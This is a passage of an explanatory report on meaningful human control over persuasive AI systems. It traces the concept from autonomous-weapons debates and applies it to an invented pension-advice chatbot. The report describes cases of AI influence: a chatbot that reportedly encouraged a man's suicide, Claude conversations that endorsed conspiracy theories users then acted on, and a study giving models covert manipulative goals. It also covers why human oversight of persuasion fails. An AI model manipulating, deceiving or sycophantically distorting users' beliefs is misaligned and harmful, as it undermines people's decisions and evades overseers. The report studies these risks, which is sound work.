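# Meaningful human control over persuasive AI systems

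## What are persuasive AI systems, and what is meaningful human control?

A persuasive AI system changes what people believe or choose, by communicating with them or by arranging the options they see. The term includes systems that nobody built to persuade. A video feed that keeps someone watching past midnight counts, as does a chatbot that talks a customer into a purchase.

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act with some independence. It requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its effects be traceable to a person who can fairly be held responsible for them. Campaigners and diplomats developed the idea for autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to vehicles, medicine and software that gives advice. They have recently extended it to persuasive systems, where it is harder to apply because these systems influence the judgement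 of the people who might control them.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion is used broadly here to mean any communication that changes a person's beliefs or behaviour, whatever means it uses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who gets a reluctant client to exercise. The coach may cite sound evidence about health and shame the client about their body in the same session, and real persuasion often mixes methods in this way.

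Rational persuasion changes a person's mind with evidence and reasons they can examine. For example, a doctor might explain what a drug does and its side effects, then leave the patient to decide. Rational persuasion can still lead to bad results. El-Sayed and colleagues note that good arguments may convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal when neither party knows the child is allergic to an ingredient.

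Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. For example, a parent manipulates an adult daughter by making her feel like a terrible person for spending one holiday elsewhere. Deception, which most of this literature treats as a special case of manipulation, means deliberately causing a false belief. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants their partner to clean the house and so pretends that a mother is coming to visit, which leaves the partner reasoning soundly from a false belief.

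Coercion restricts a person's options until only one reasonable course is left, as when a manager threatens to fire an employee who refuses to work the weekend unpaid. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them or much changing their cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea, and their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level but still offers cake at the same price. They also recommended default settings that encourage people to save for retirement.

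### Where the borders are in dispute

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define "persuasion". Some count threats and force, while others, such as Susser and colleagues, use the word only for rational persuasion. This disagreement is mostly about labels and matters less than the disputes about manipulation.

One concerns whether manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can take that into account when they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) raises the difficulty that people routinely call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open cases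 are failed attempts at concealment, which fits some guilt trips but hardly fits a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. If manipulation has to be hidden, a clear notice that a chatbot is trying to sell something would do much to prevent it, but if open pressure can manipulate too, the notice may do very little.

Some other accounts define manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or reason. Others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each handles some cases well and misses others. Several philosophers therefore accept either one as sufficient, and a few, such as Shlomo Cohen, hold that manipulation has no strict definition, only clearer and less clear cases. Calling every non-rational influence manipulation would be too broad, because graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, or a good suit at a job interview,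 work partly on feeling, and few people object to either.

Nudges are a borderline case of manipulation. Their defenders argue that some presentation is unavoidable: a surgeon has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an analogy. Passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man to shove a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Susser and colleagues judge nudges case by case. They do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels help people to reflect, but they find the cafeteria's food placement plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified by its benefits.

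Intent is the hardest question in defining manipulation by software. Many definitions require that the manipulator intend to manipulate, and a ranking algorithm does not obviously intend anything. Michael Klenk has proposed that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method shows that person any real reasons. On his view, a company could manipulate people through a product without intending to. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definition and classify an AI system's output by how it works and its likely effect on someone's decision-making. The definition of manipulation given above also leaves out intent. Who is to blame is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

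### Four kinds of system

Persuasive systems differ in what they can change about a person's situation.

A recommender feed, such as the stream of posts on a social network, influences a person by choosing which items they see and in what order, without needing to make any argument of its own. From far more material than anyone could read, the system selects what it predicts will hold that person's attention, and it updates the prediction with every click.

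A nudging app adjusts prompts, defaults and timing. A savings app might preselect a monthly amount, or send a reminder on payday instead of the week before. Digital nudges are also personal, unlike a cafeteria shelf, which looks the same to everyone in the queue. Susser and colleagues describe websites and apps as adaptive choice environments, which use data about a person to reconfigure themselves in real time and keep learning as the person uses them.

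A chatbot adjusts the argument itself by choosing which facts to mention, how to frame them, and how to answer an objection. El-Sayed and colleagues identify this back-and-forth as a new source of risk because the system can change its approach in response to what the user has just typed. It can also draw on what it knows about the user. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment on AI-assisted decisions in which advice that used personal context changed what participants decided, although it added no new evidence and did not alter how trustworthy or competent they found the agent. People may therefore be poor judges of how much a chatbot has influenced them. In the same experiment, matching the participant's conversational style had no statistically significant effect.

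An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. It can influence users through something like a relationship, by adjusting its tone, warmth and references to earlier conversations over weeks or months. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long interactions allow persuasion in steps so small that the user may not notice them. Such influence does not require a persuasive purpose. The same paper cites the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him to end his life.

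The four kinds overlap in actual products. A shopping site may rank its goods, preselect a delivery option and offer a chatbot on the same page.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the term to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister told parliament that weapons systems would "always be under human control". The defence ministry's doctrine was less firm. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as a small technical step that would be legal if the system applied the laws of war appropriately.

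Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) argued that a promise of human control alone would rule out almost no weapons, because even a fully autonomous weapon has a human somewhere who sets the parameters of its mission. The organisation asked for control over each individual attack, with at least three elements. The people responsible must have adequate information, including why the system has suggested a particular target. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

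A second paper, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), introduced a lasting example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is part of the process but has no useful control over it. The paper also examined weapons already in service that search an area for, say, the heat of a vehicle engine and strike the first match, which could be a tank or a school bus. A commander keeps some control over such a weapon by limiting where and for how long it searches. Article 36 also asked how far programming could itself count as a form of human control, a question that anyone who wants to hold a chatbot's makers to the same standard has to answer.

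By 2016, the case for meaningful human control rested on two premises, which Roff and Moyes (2016) set out for delegates at UN talks in Geneva in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a human who presses a button on a computer's signal, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not provide meaningful control.

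Many states accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than a ban on autonomous weapons. According to Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, this was because the phrase left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and negotiators did not have to define "autonomy". Its vagueness made it popular but has not produced a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that UN talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. The phrase remains in use, and in the same month the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states, in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), to act now to preserve meaningful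 human control over the use of force.

Meanwhile the idea had spread beyond weapons, because the worry about the fire button applies to other systems too. The driver of a partly automated car may have too little time to take over when the automation fails. A recruiter may follow a ranking of candidates without knowing what produced it. Abbink and colleagues introduce a handbook that covers automated vehicles, robots in medicine and care, and recommender and decision-support systems, as well as military uses. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the demand to medicine: a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to correct it, and the correction must take effect. Abbink and colleagues note that more human control is not always better, since a self-driving car, unlike a human driver, cannot be drunk. The detailed requirements of the standard are still unsettled. The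 most influential philosophical account sets two conditions, that the system responds to human reasons ("tracking") and that it can be linked to a responsible person ("tracing").

### Designer, operator, user

Discussions of who controls a persuasive system involve three roles. The designer is whoever builds and trains the model or product. The operator is the organisation that uses it and sets its goals and instructions. The user is the person who interacts with it and whose beliefs or choices it may change. EU law usually calls the designer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". Writers on weapons use "operator" for the individual at the controls, but in this report it nearly always means an organisation. One company can be both designer and operator, as when an AI developer runs its own chatbot.

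This report's running example is an invented pension firm that licenses a language model from an AI company to offer its customers advice at any hour. The AI company is the designer, and the firm is the operator. The firm writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that customers normally do not see. In it, the firm instructs the model to help savers plan for retirement and to favour the firm's own fund. A saver, the user, then opens the chat and asks where to put her money.

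The chatbot's reply could use most of the kinds of influence. It might set out the fees and past returns of several funds, including the firm's, and explain the case for each, which would be rational persuasion. It might list the firm's fund first, with a button already selected, which would be a nudge. It might play on her fear of being poor in old age until she stops comparing funds, or it might invent a return that the fund never earned. Coercion is unlikely, since she can close the window.

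*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, tested a similar arrangement. The researchers gave a model a covert goal in its system prompt and let people discuss finance, health or public policy with it. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal without those techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The pension firm's prompt resembles the second because it contains a hidden preference but no instruction to manipulate, though it doesn't mention honesty.

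The firm's two instructions are compatible as long as its own fund suits the saver. They conflict if that fund charges more than a rival fund that would serve her equally well. The model then has to give one instruction more weight than the other, in a conversation that no employee of the firm is reading. The designer's training and the operator's wording both affect how the model weighs them, but the saver sees only the advice.

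## What conditions make human control meaningful?

The pension firm could try to control its chatbot by having an employee approve every reply before a customer sees it. But if the employee had only a few seconds per reply and no way to check its claims, they would be in much the same position as the person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what control requires besides a human being present. Much later work builds on their theory or criticizes it.

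One account of meaningful human control starts from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Some opponents of compatibilism tie responsibility to a special power of choice that only humans have, which makes it hard to see how anyone could stay responsible for a decision they leave to a machine. Compatibilists instead judge responsibility by the kind of control a person had over what happened, and a person can have control through a machine.

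### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the kind of control that responsibility requires "guidance control". In their 1998 theory, the mechanism, or process, that leads someone to act must be moderately responsive to reasons and must be the person's own.

A mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons to act differently and to act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go outside, such as a person in the street who needs help, but be unable to act on it. The test uses what would happen in other circumstances to find out how the actual mechanism works, much as a glass counts as fragile because it would break if it fell.

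A person owns a mechanism when they have taken responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition, because they chose a method they knew to be random and cannot shift responsibility for the result to it.

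A process can respond to reasons and still not belong to the person in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion, strong nudging, brainwashing and indoctrination among the influences that defeat ownership. Under such influence, they write, a person's behaviour is "clearly responsive to someone's reasons, but not to the agent's reasons". Their theory therefore already counts manipulation as a loss of control, without a separate rule for persuasive machines. They do not specify how strong a nudge must be to defeat ownership, but a preselected button alone would probably not be enough.

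The pension chat involves both the firm's control over the chatbot and the saver's control over her own decision. If the chatbot frightens her into buying the firm's fund, as the firm intended, she has lost some control over her decision even though the firm still controls the chatbot.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply guidance control to technology by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. A commander who launches an armed drone, for example, acts partly through its software. The whole system of people and devices must therefore respond to reasons, a requirement they call tracking. A system meets this requirement if its behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or the relevant facts were different.

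The tracking condition takes its name from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which explains why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge. Suppose a viewer watching the Wimbledon final on television sees Roger Federer about to beat Rafael Nadal, switches it off and concludes that Federer is champion. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Federer later wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief is true and they had good grounds for it, but they would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

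Nozick's remedy is a pair of conditionals. Let P be a fact that matters, such as the presence of children near a military target, and let M be the method or system that someone uses to find out about it. M tracks P if both of these hold:

- If P were not the case, M would not report P.
- If P were the case, M would report P.

A system can give correct answers without meeting these conditions. Researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which most of the wolves, but not the huskies, had snow behind them. The classifier sorted new pictures correctly by detecting snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

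A system under meaningful human control has to track reasons as well as facts. The pension chatbot would fail to track the facts if it recommended cautious funds to older savers because of their formal writing style rather than their age. Its advice would look sound until it recommended the same funds to a 25-year-old who wrote formally. Or suppose a saver says she cares less about her own income than about leaving money to her children. If the chatbot would recommend the firm's fund whatever she said, it is not tracking her reasons, even if that fund happens to suit her.

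Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect tracking. A system that works with probabilities can pass if it responds reliably enough, and the threshold depends on the setting. They would expect a healthcare robot to respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot would, which suggests a stricter test for AI companions than for a site that recommends shoes. Designers can also change the surroundings so that hard cases do not arise. Separate lanes would keep automated cars away from cyclists they cannot handle safely, and the pension firm could send every customer who mentions debt to a human adviser.

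### Tracing

The tracing condition adapts the idea of ownership. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

With complex technology, tracing responsibility can involve many people. Aircraft carry collision avoidance systems that can swerve faster than a pilot can think. Pilots can override these systems but normally defer to them in an emergency. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, or to have someone else check it. A pilot who could have checked and did not may be responsible for a later collision, even if they could no longer prevent it. If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility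 may trace back to the engineers, inspectors or designers. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or needlessly difficult.

The pension firm is in a similar position to the pilot. Before opening the chatbot to customers, the firm could ask it the same question while posing as savers with different ages, debts and plans, and check whether the advice changes as it should. The AI company would have to give the firm enough access and information to run this test.

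Tracing requires at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapons programme could fail this test without anyone intending misuse. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Similarly, the AI company's engineers might know that the model leans towards whatever fund the prompt favours, while the manager who answers for the firm's advice believes that it is impartial. Explaining the system to the manager would do more to close this responsibility gap than formally naming the manager as responsible.

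### What control does not guarantee

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but these may be those of designers, operators or legislators rather than the user's. For example, an automated car should obey traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry. This is sensible for cars, but it also means that a chatbot could be under meaningful human control because it closely follows the firm's reasons, even if it serves the user badly. The theory also takes the relevant reasons as given, although a persuasive system may change them.

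People can also use a system under their control for bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They argue that both conditions hold, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. A firm that wanted to frighten its customers and obtained a model that reliably did so would also meet both conditions.

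This conclusion depends on whose reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral judgement, which their definition does not settle. Two people could agree on the theory and on all the facts about the pension chatbot, and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control. Customers therefore learn little from an operator's claim to have its system under control unless the operator also says whose reasons the system follows.

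### Four design properties

Because the two conditions do not specify what an engineer should build, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) derive four properties that are more practical from them in *Meaningful human control*. The group, which included van den Hoven, developed the properties through structured brainstorming across engineering, philosophy and design, and did not test them experimentally. They consider each property necessary, but do not think all four together guarantee control. Each is a matter of degree, and they do not say how much is enough.

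One of their two examples is similar to the pension chatbot. An employer uses software to score recorded job interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. Neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores.

A system should have an explicit moral operating domain, and the AI should stay within it. Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which automated driving can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system *ought* to do, since it may be capable of things it should not do. The pension chatbot's domain might include comparing fees and explaining risk, but exclude playing on fear or advising someone who seems confused. The firm's prompt mentions none of this. Writing it down would force the firm to decide which of its two instructions comes first when they conflict. The group expects such boundaries to stay blurred, and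 wants people to be able to decide that AI should not be used at all in some settings.

People and AI also need compatible representations of the task, their roles and each other's limits. In hiring, employers, applicants and software may all use different definitions of "competence". The word "suitable" could cause the same problem in the pension chat. The saver may take it to mean that she is unlikely to lose money, the firm may use it for any fund it can lawfully sell her, and the model may have learned some mixture of the two in training. The saver also misunderstands the chatbot's role if she thinks it is an independent adviser.

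No one should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who signs off on the software's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has final authority but does not really use it. At the pension firm, an employee who reads a sample of conversations a month later cannot help savers who have already moved their money. The saver has full authority to refuse the advice, but if she cannot tell whether it is any good, the rule implies that clicking "accept" should not make her responsible for it.

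Finally, there should be explicit links between what the AI does and people who know they are responsible. With a forward link, anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system knows at the time that they are responsible for it, even if the AI carries it out. With a backward link, investigators can readily find the human decisions behind any outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, since it requires records. The pension firm could require a named manager to approve the line that favours its own fund, and could log which versions of the prompt and model produced each reply. Investigators could use the log to find out who wrote the instruction, but not how much it affected the model's replies in a particular conversation.

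The doctoral thesis *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025) applies the four properties to personal AI assistants that might manage a user's diary, buy tickets or negotiate contracts. The moral operating domain is hard to specify for an assistant with so many possible tasks. The properties can also conflict with good performance. An assistant that works out what its user would want if they had more time and knowledge might serve them better than one that follows their current wishes. But its actions would be harder to understand, so the user might accept a mistake on the assumption that the assistant knew better. A chatbot that only discusses pensions has a narrower domain, but it could mislead its users in the same way.

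### Disputes about the framework

The phrase "meaningful human control" is ambiguous. It may mean that the control must come with enough time and information to be useful, that the human must have the right competence, or that people should keep certain matters for themselves, such as judging what makes a good life. It is also unclear who should control what. With a pension chatbot, the AI company controls the training data, the firm that deploys it controls the prompt, the saver controls what she types, and a government can decide whether chatbots may recommend pensions at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one of the people involved to have the right understanding, which may leave everyone else with very little control.

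Another dispute concerns which reasons a system should track. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, on which a person acts, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. A saver who wants to buy a fund because she wrongly believes that the state guarantees it has a motivating reason to buy it, but the supposed guarantee gives her no normative reason. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) examines Herman Veluwenkamp's proposal that systems should track only normative reasons. The proposal fits guidance control well, because people with a severe addiction act on their desires all the time but lack the ability to act on good reasons to stop.

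Kozlovski objects by describing a gambling addict who tells an automated car to drive to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. A pension chatbot that tracked only normative reasons would not exploit the saver's mistake about the guarantee, but it might override a choice that was hers to make.

Normative reasons may also do little to show who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everyone. If so, knowing that a chatbot responds to a good reason to avoid high fees does not show whether the firm, the AI company or the saver controls the chatbot. We would have to determine that by tracing alone.

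Kozlovski's main argument is that reasons often fail to settle a choice. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. A system could identify and weigh every relevant reason and still have no basis for choosing. Tracking only normative reasons does not solve this, and an explicit moral domain may rule out some options but leave several acceptable ones. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose ranking reasons by how close they are to the immediate action, so that a driver's general aim of getting home safely outranks a momentary wish to swerve. Kozlovski finds that this does not solve the problem either.

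A saver might have good reasons to choose a steady fund and equally good reasons to choose a riskier one with higher expected growth. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that people shape their own lives by committing themselves to an option when their reasons don't settle the choice. If the saver asks a chatbot for advice and the order or wording of its reply tips her towards one fund, the chatbot has made part of that commitment for her. An auditor would find it hard to detect this influence, because either choice would look reasonable.

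Delegation creates a further difficulty, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox. As Kuilman presents it, people give up direct control of a task to have it done more easily or effectively, and so risk losing control altogether. A saver who lets the chatbot watch her investments has less to worry about but is also less likely to notice if its advice begins to favour the firm. The paradox is a reason to keep a system's domain small when the stakes are high, but hardly a reason never to delegate, since people take a similar risk with human brokers.

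Kuilman also argues that tracing needs explicit norms about who ought to answer for what. Knowing who caused an outcome and who could have foreseen it does not settle who is responsible when a product encouraged an action without forcing it. Kuilman suggests that responsibility for such influence lies more with those who profit from it.

Wood (2026), writing mainly about weapons, objects that the tracking condition requires too much of machines. A thermostat cannot respond to moral reasons, yet its owner controls it. Suppose a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and may fall ill if the office is cold. The thermostat cannot detect this, and if the owner forgets to turn up the heating, the owner is at fault. Wood thinks the same is true of a smart thermostat that cools the room because its owner is wearing a thick sweater. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a partial answer,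 because their "system" includes the people who use the device. They also accept that a device can be under control when it does not respond to some moral reasons but does respond to those of whoever deploys it. The objection is stronger against anyone who expects the software itself to do the moral reasoning.

Article 36 accepted that commanders keep some control over a weapon by limiting where and for how long it searches. Wood goes further and argues that limits set before launch can be enough, even if nobody supervises the weapon afterward. Wood calls systems that carry out human intentions this way "will-extending" and systems that replace human will "will-offloading". The pension firm could also set limits, such as a list of approved funds and a block on any figure not in its official documents.

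However, Wood's argument assumes that the system stops learning once it is in use. This excludes recommender feeds, which keep learning from their users. It is less clear whether the argument applies to a chatbot whose underlying model stays fixed but which adapts its replies to each user during a conversation.

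## How does overseeing persuasion differ from overseeing a weapon or a car?

A commander who confines a weapon to a certain area can check afterwards whether it struck anything outside that area. The pension firm can likewise check whether its chatbot recommended only approved funds. But the firm's accounts don't show whether a saver bought an approved fund after a fair explanation of its costs or after an hour of alarming messages about old age.

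| | Weapon or car | Persuasive system |
|---|---|---|
| Does the effect pass through the affected person's own decision? | Rarely | Yes |
| Is a failure visible? | Usually, because it leaves damage | Often not, because a bad choice can look like any other |
| Is there a moment to intervene? | Often, though it may last only seconds | Sometimes, as before a payment, but beliefs can shift gradually |
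| Is the overseer also the target? | Sometimes at physical risk, as a driver is | Always, when users oversee their own conversations |
| How many interactions are there, and how private are they? | Many car journeys, mostly on public roads; far fewer strikes, often secret | Very many, mostly private and each different |
| Can anyone undo the effect? | Not a death, and not every injury | Often a payment, less easily a belief |

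### An effect that needs the user's decision

A missile or a car can injure people without their agreement, although a pedestrian may be able to jump out of the car's way. A persuasive AI system affects a saver's money only if she decides to move it.

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) models software whose reward depends on what its user does. The software picks an action, such as recommending a video. The user responds, the software learns from the response, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, the software picks the action with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the rewards from each possible response, weighted by how likely that response is.

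Suppose an advertising system earns money only when someone clicks. An advert that pays 50 cents a click and has a 2% chance of being clicked is worth 1 cent on average. Another pays 20 cents but has a 10% chance, so it is worth 2 cents, and the system shows that one. The system represents the user's decision as a probability, which it can raise by choosing a different advert. Burr and colleagues point out that the result may or may not suit the user, since the software is maximizing its own reward.

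The pension chatbot would fit this model closely only if someone trained it on sales. It could still persuade without such training.

A road safety regulator can treat any crash as unwelcome, but an overseer of persuasion cannot treat every change in behaviour as a failure, because the effect depends on a person's decision. If more savers choose a firm's fund after talking to its chatbot, they may have learned that the fund was cheaper than they thought. Intervention is also more delicate, because a manager who blocks a saver's transfer overrides her wishes, while an officer who calls off a strike does not override those of the people in the target area.

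### The choices nobody can pick out

Suppose one million savers talk to the chatbot. Without it, 30% would have chosen the firm's fund, and after talking to it, 33% do. Assume for now that the chatbot turned nobody away from the fund.

- Savers who would have chosen the fund anyway: 300,000
- Savers who chose it after the conversation: 330,000
- Extra choices: 30,000
- Extra choices as a share of all who chose it: 30,000 ÷ 330,000 = 1/11, or about 9%

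For any one saver who bought the fund, then, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is 1 in 11. No one can tell from a single conversation whether it did, because a saver who would have bought the fund anyway may have asked the same questions, received the same answers and thanked the chatbot just as warmly.

The 1 in 11 figure is a minimum. If the chatbot put off 20,000 people who would otherwise have chosen the fund, it must have won over 50,000 others to reach the same total. The chance that it won over any one chooser would then be 50,000 in 330,000, or about 15%. The firm's sales figures would be the same in both cases.

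The firm would also have to estimate the 30%, which it could do by withholding the chatbot from some savers at random and comparing the two groups. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), it would need about 3,800 savers in each group to detect a gap of three percentage points. A firm with a few hundred customers could shift their choices by this much without ever knowing it. Even a good estimate would not show whether the extra choices were bad, or who should be held responsible for them.

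### Why crashes are easier to count

Crashes are much easier to count. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires certain companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defines a crash as "any physical impact" between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The agency chose a broad, objective definition so that companies would make fewer subjective judgements. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning about them.

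The rule is also limited to crashes in which the automation was on at the time or within the 30 seconds before. An equivalent for pension advice is hard to imagine, because a saver might move her money a month after the conversation, having also read a newspaper article and asked her brother.

A serious error on the roads tends to come to light eventually, even though crash reports are incomplete because NHTSA does not require companies to report near-misses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a driver who died in 2016 because the car's software mistook a large white truck for a piece of the sky. The collision exposed an error that the driver could not have seen in the software.

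A person misled by a chatbot may never discover it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some users had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot endorsed, and had apparently acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users expressed no regret and still believed the theories.

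A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many such cases. It might even count them as successes, because in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users did come back to say they regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted for them, often to partners or relatives. Sharma and colleagues could detect such harm only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they regard their counts as a likely lower bound.

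### When to step in, and who can do it

An operator can sometimes call off a strike, and a driver can brake, but they may have very little time to act and may not use it. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian after the system failed to brake in time and the human operator did not intervene.

Someone overseeing a conversation usually has more time to intervene than someone overseeing a weapon or a car, but may see no sign of when to do so. In the conversations where Claude could have distorted someone's beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that the problem usually grew over time. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, in some cases over 50 exchanges or more. A reviewer who saw only one reply from the middle might think it a little too agreeable and see no reason to stop the conversation.

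The user is often the only person present who could step in, but she is also the person the system is influencing. A driver can be both overseer and victim too, as the driver who died in 2016 was, but a driver who distrusts the automation can look at the road. The saver has to decide whether the chatbot is influencing her unfairly, using judgement that the chatbot may itself be influencing. She can check facts such as the fund's charges elsewhere, but that won't settle how much she ought to fear being poor.

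Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful control also requires the capacity to respond appropriately and an understanding of what the system can do. A persuasive system can weaken both during normal use. Telling users about its purpose helps somewhat. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot had less influence on people who knew it was meant to persuade them, but it still had some.

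Someone at the company could oversee the conversation instead and would have less at stake than the saver, but a reviewer who reads a persuasive argument is also exposed to it. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, recount how Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 to investigate whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, used discriminatory language. As he talked to it, he came to believe that it was sentient, and he went public with this claim after Google put him on leave. Google had not intended the model to convince him of this. His case shows that being assigned to check a system does not guarantee protection against being persuaded by it, though experiments would be needed to measure how often reviewers are persuaded.

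### Too many conversations, and too private

If an employee needed five minutes to read each of the million pension conversations, the job would take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work. Reading a sample is quicker but misses rare problems. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have about a 93% chance of seeing none. Yet at the same rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of them.

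The conversations also differ from one another. Burtell and Woodside compare a celebrity's endorsement with one from a virtual romantic partner. A company cannot film a separate advertisement for each customer, so everyone sees the same one, and a rival or a journalist who finds it misleading can say so. A virtual partner could suggest a restaurant that pays for the mention, or cast doubt on a political candidate, in words chosen for one person and heard by nobody else. This was a forecast in 2023, but the potential audience already existed. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft first developed in China, had attracted 660 million users by 2020.

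Privacy also limits what researchers can find out. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that summarizes patterns across conversations so that people need not read the originals. They could analyse only single transcripts, so they could not follow one user from week to week. This seriously limits the study of AI companions, whose influence may build up over months.

Vehicle regulators have an easier task. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require every such vehicle to carry a data recorder, and manufacturers to monitor performance continuously once the vehicles are on the road. The pension firm could keep a fuller record in one respect, since a chat log contains every word the system wrote. But the log would also contain the saver's debts,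 illnesses and family quarrels, which are more sensitive than most of a car's braking data, and it would not show what she would have decided without the chatbot.

### Undoing the effect

The harm done by persuasion can be easier to reverse than the harm done by weapons and cars, which can kill. A firm can return a saver's money, perhaps with compensation for what she lost in the meantime, though restoring her earlier beliefs is harder.

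*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how long such changes last. Fifty-three people rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot.

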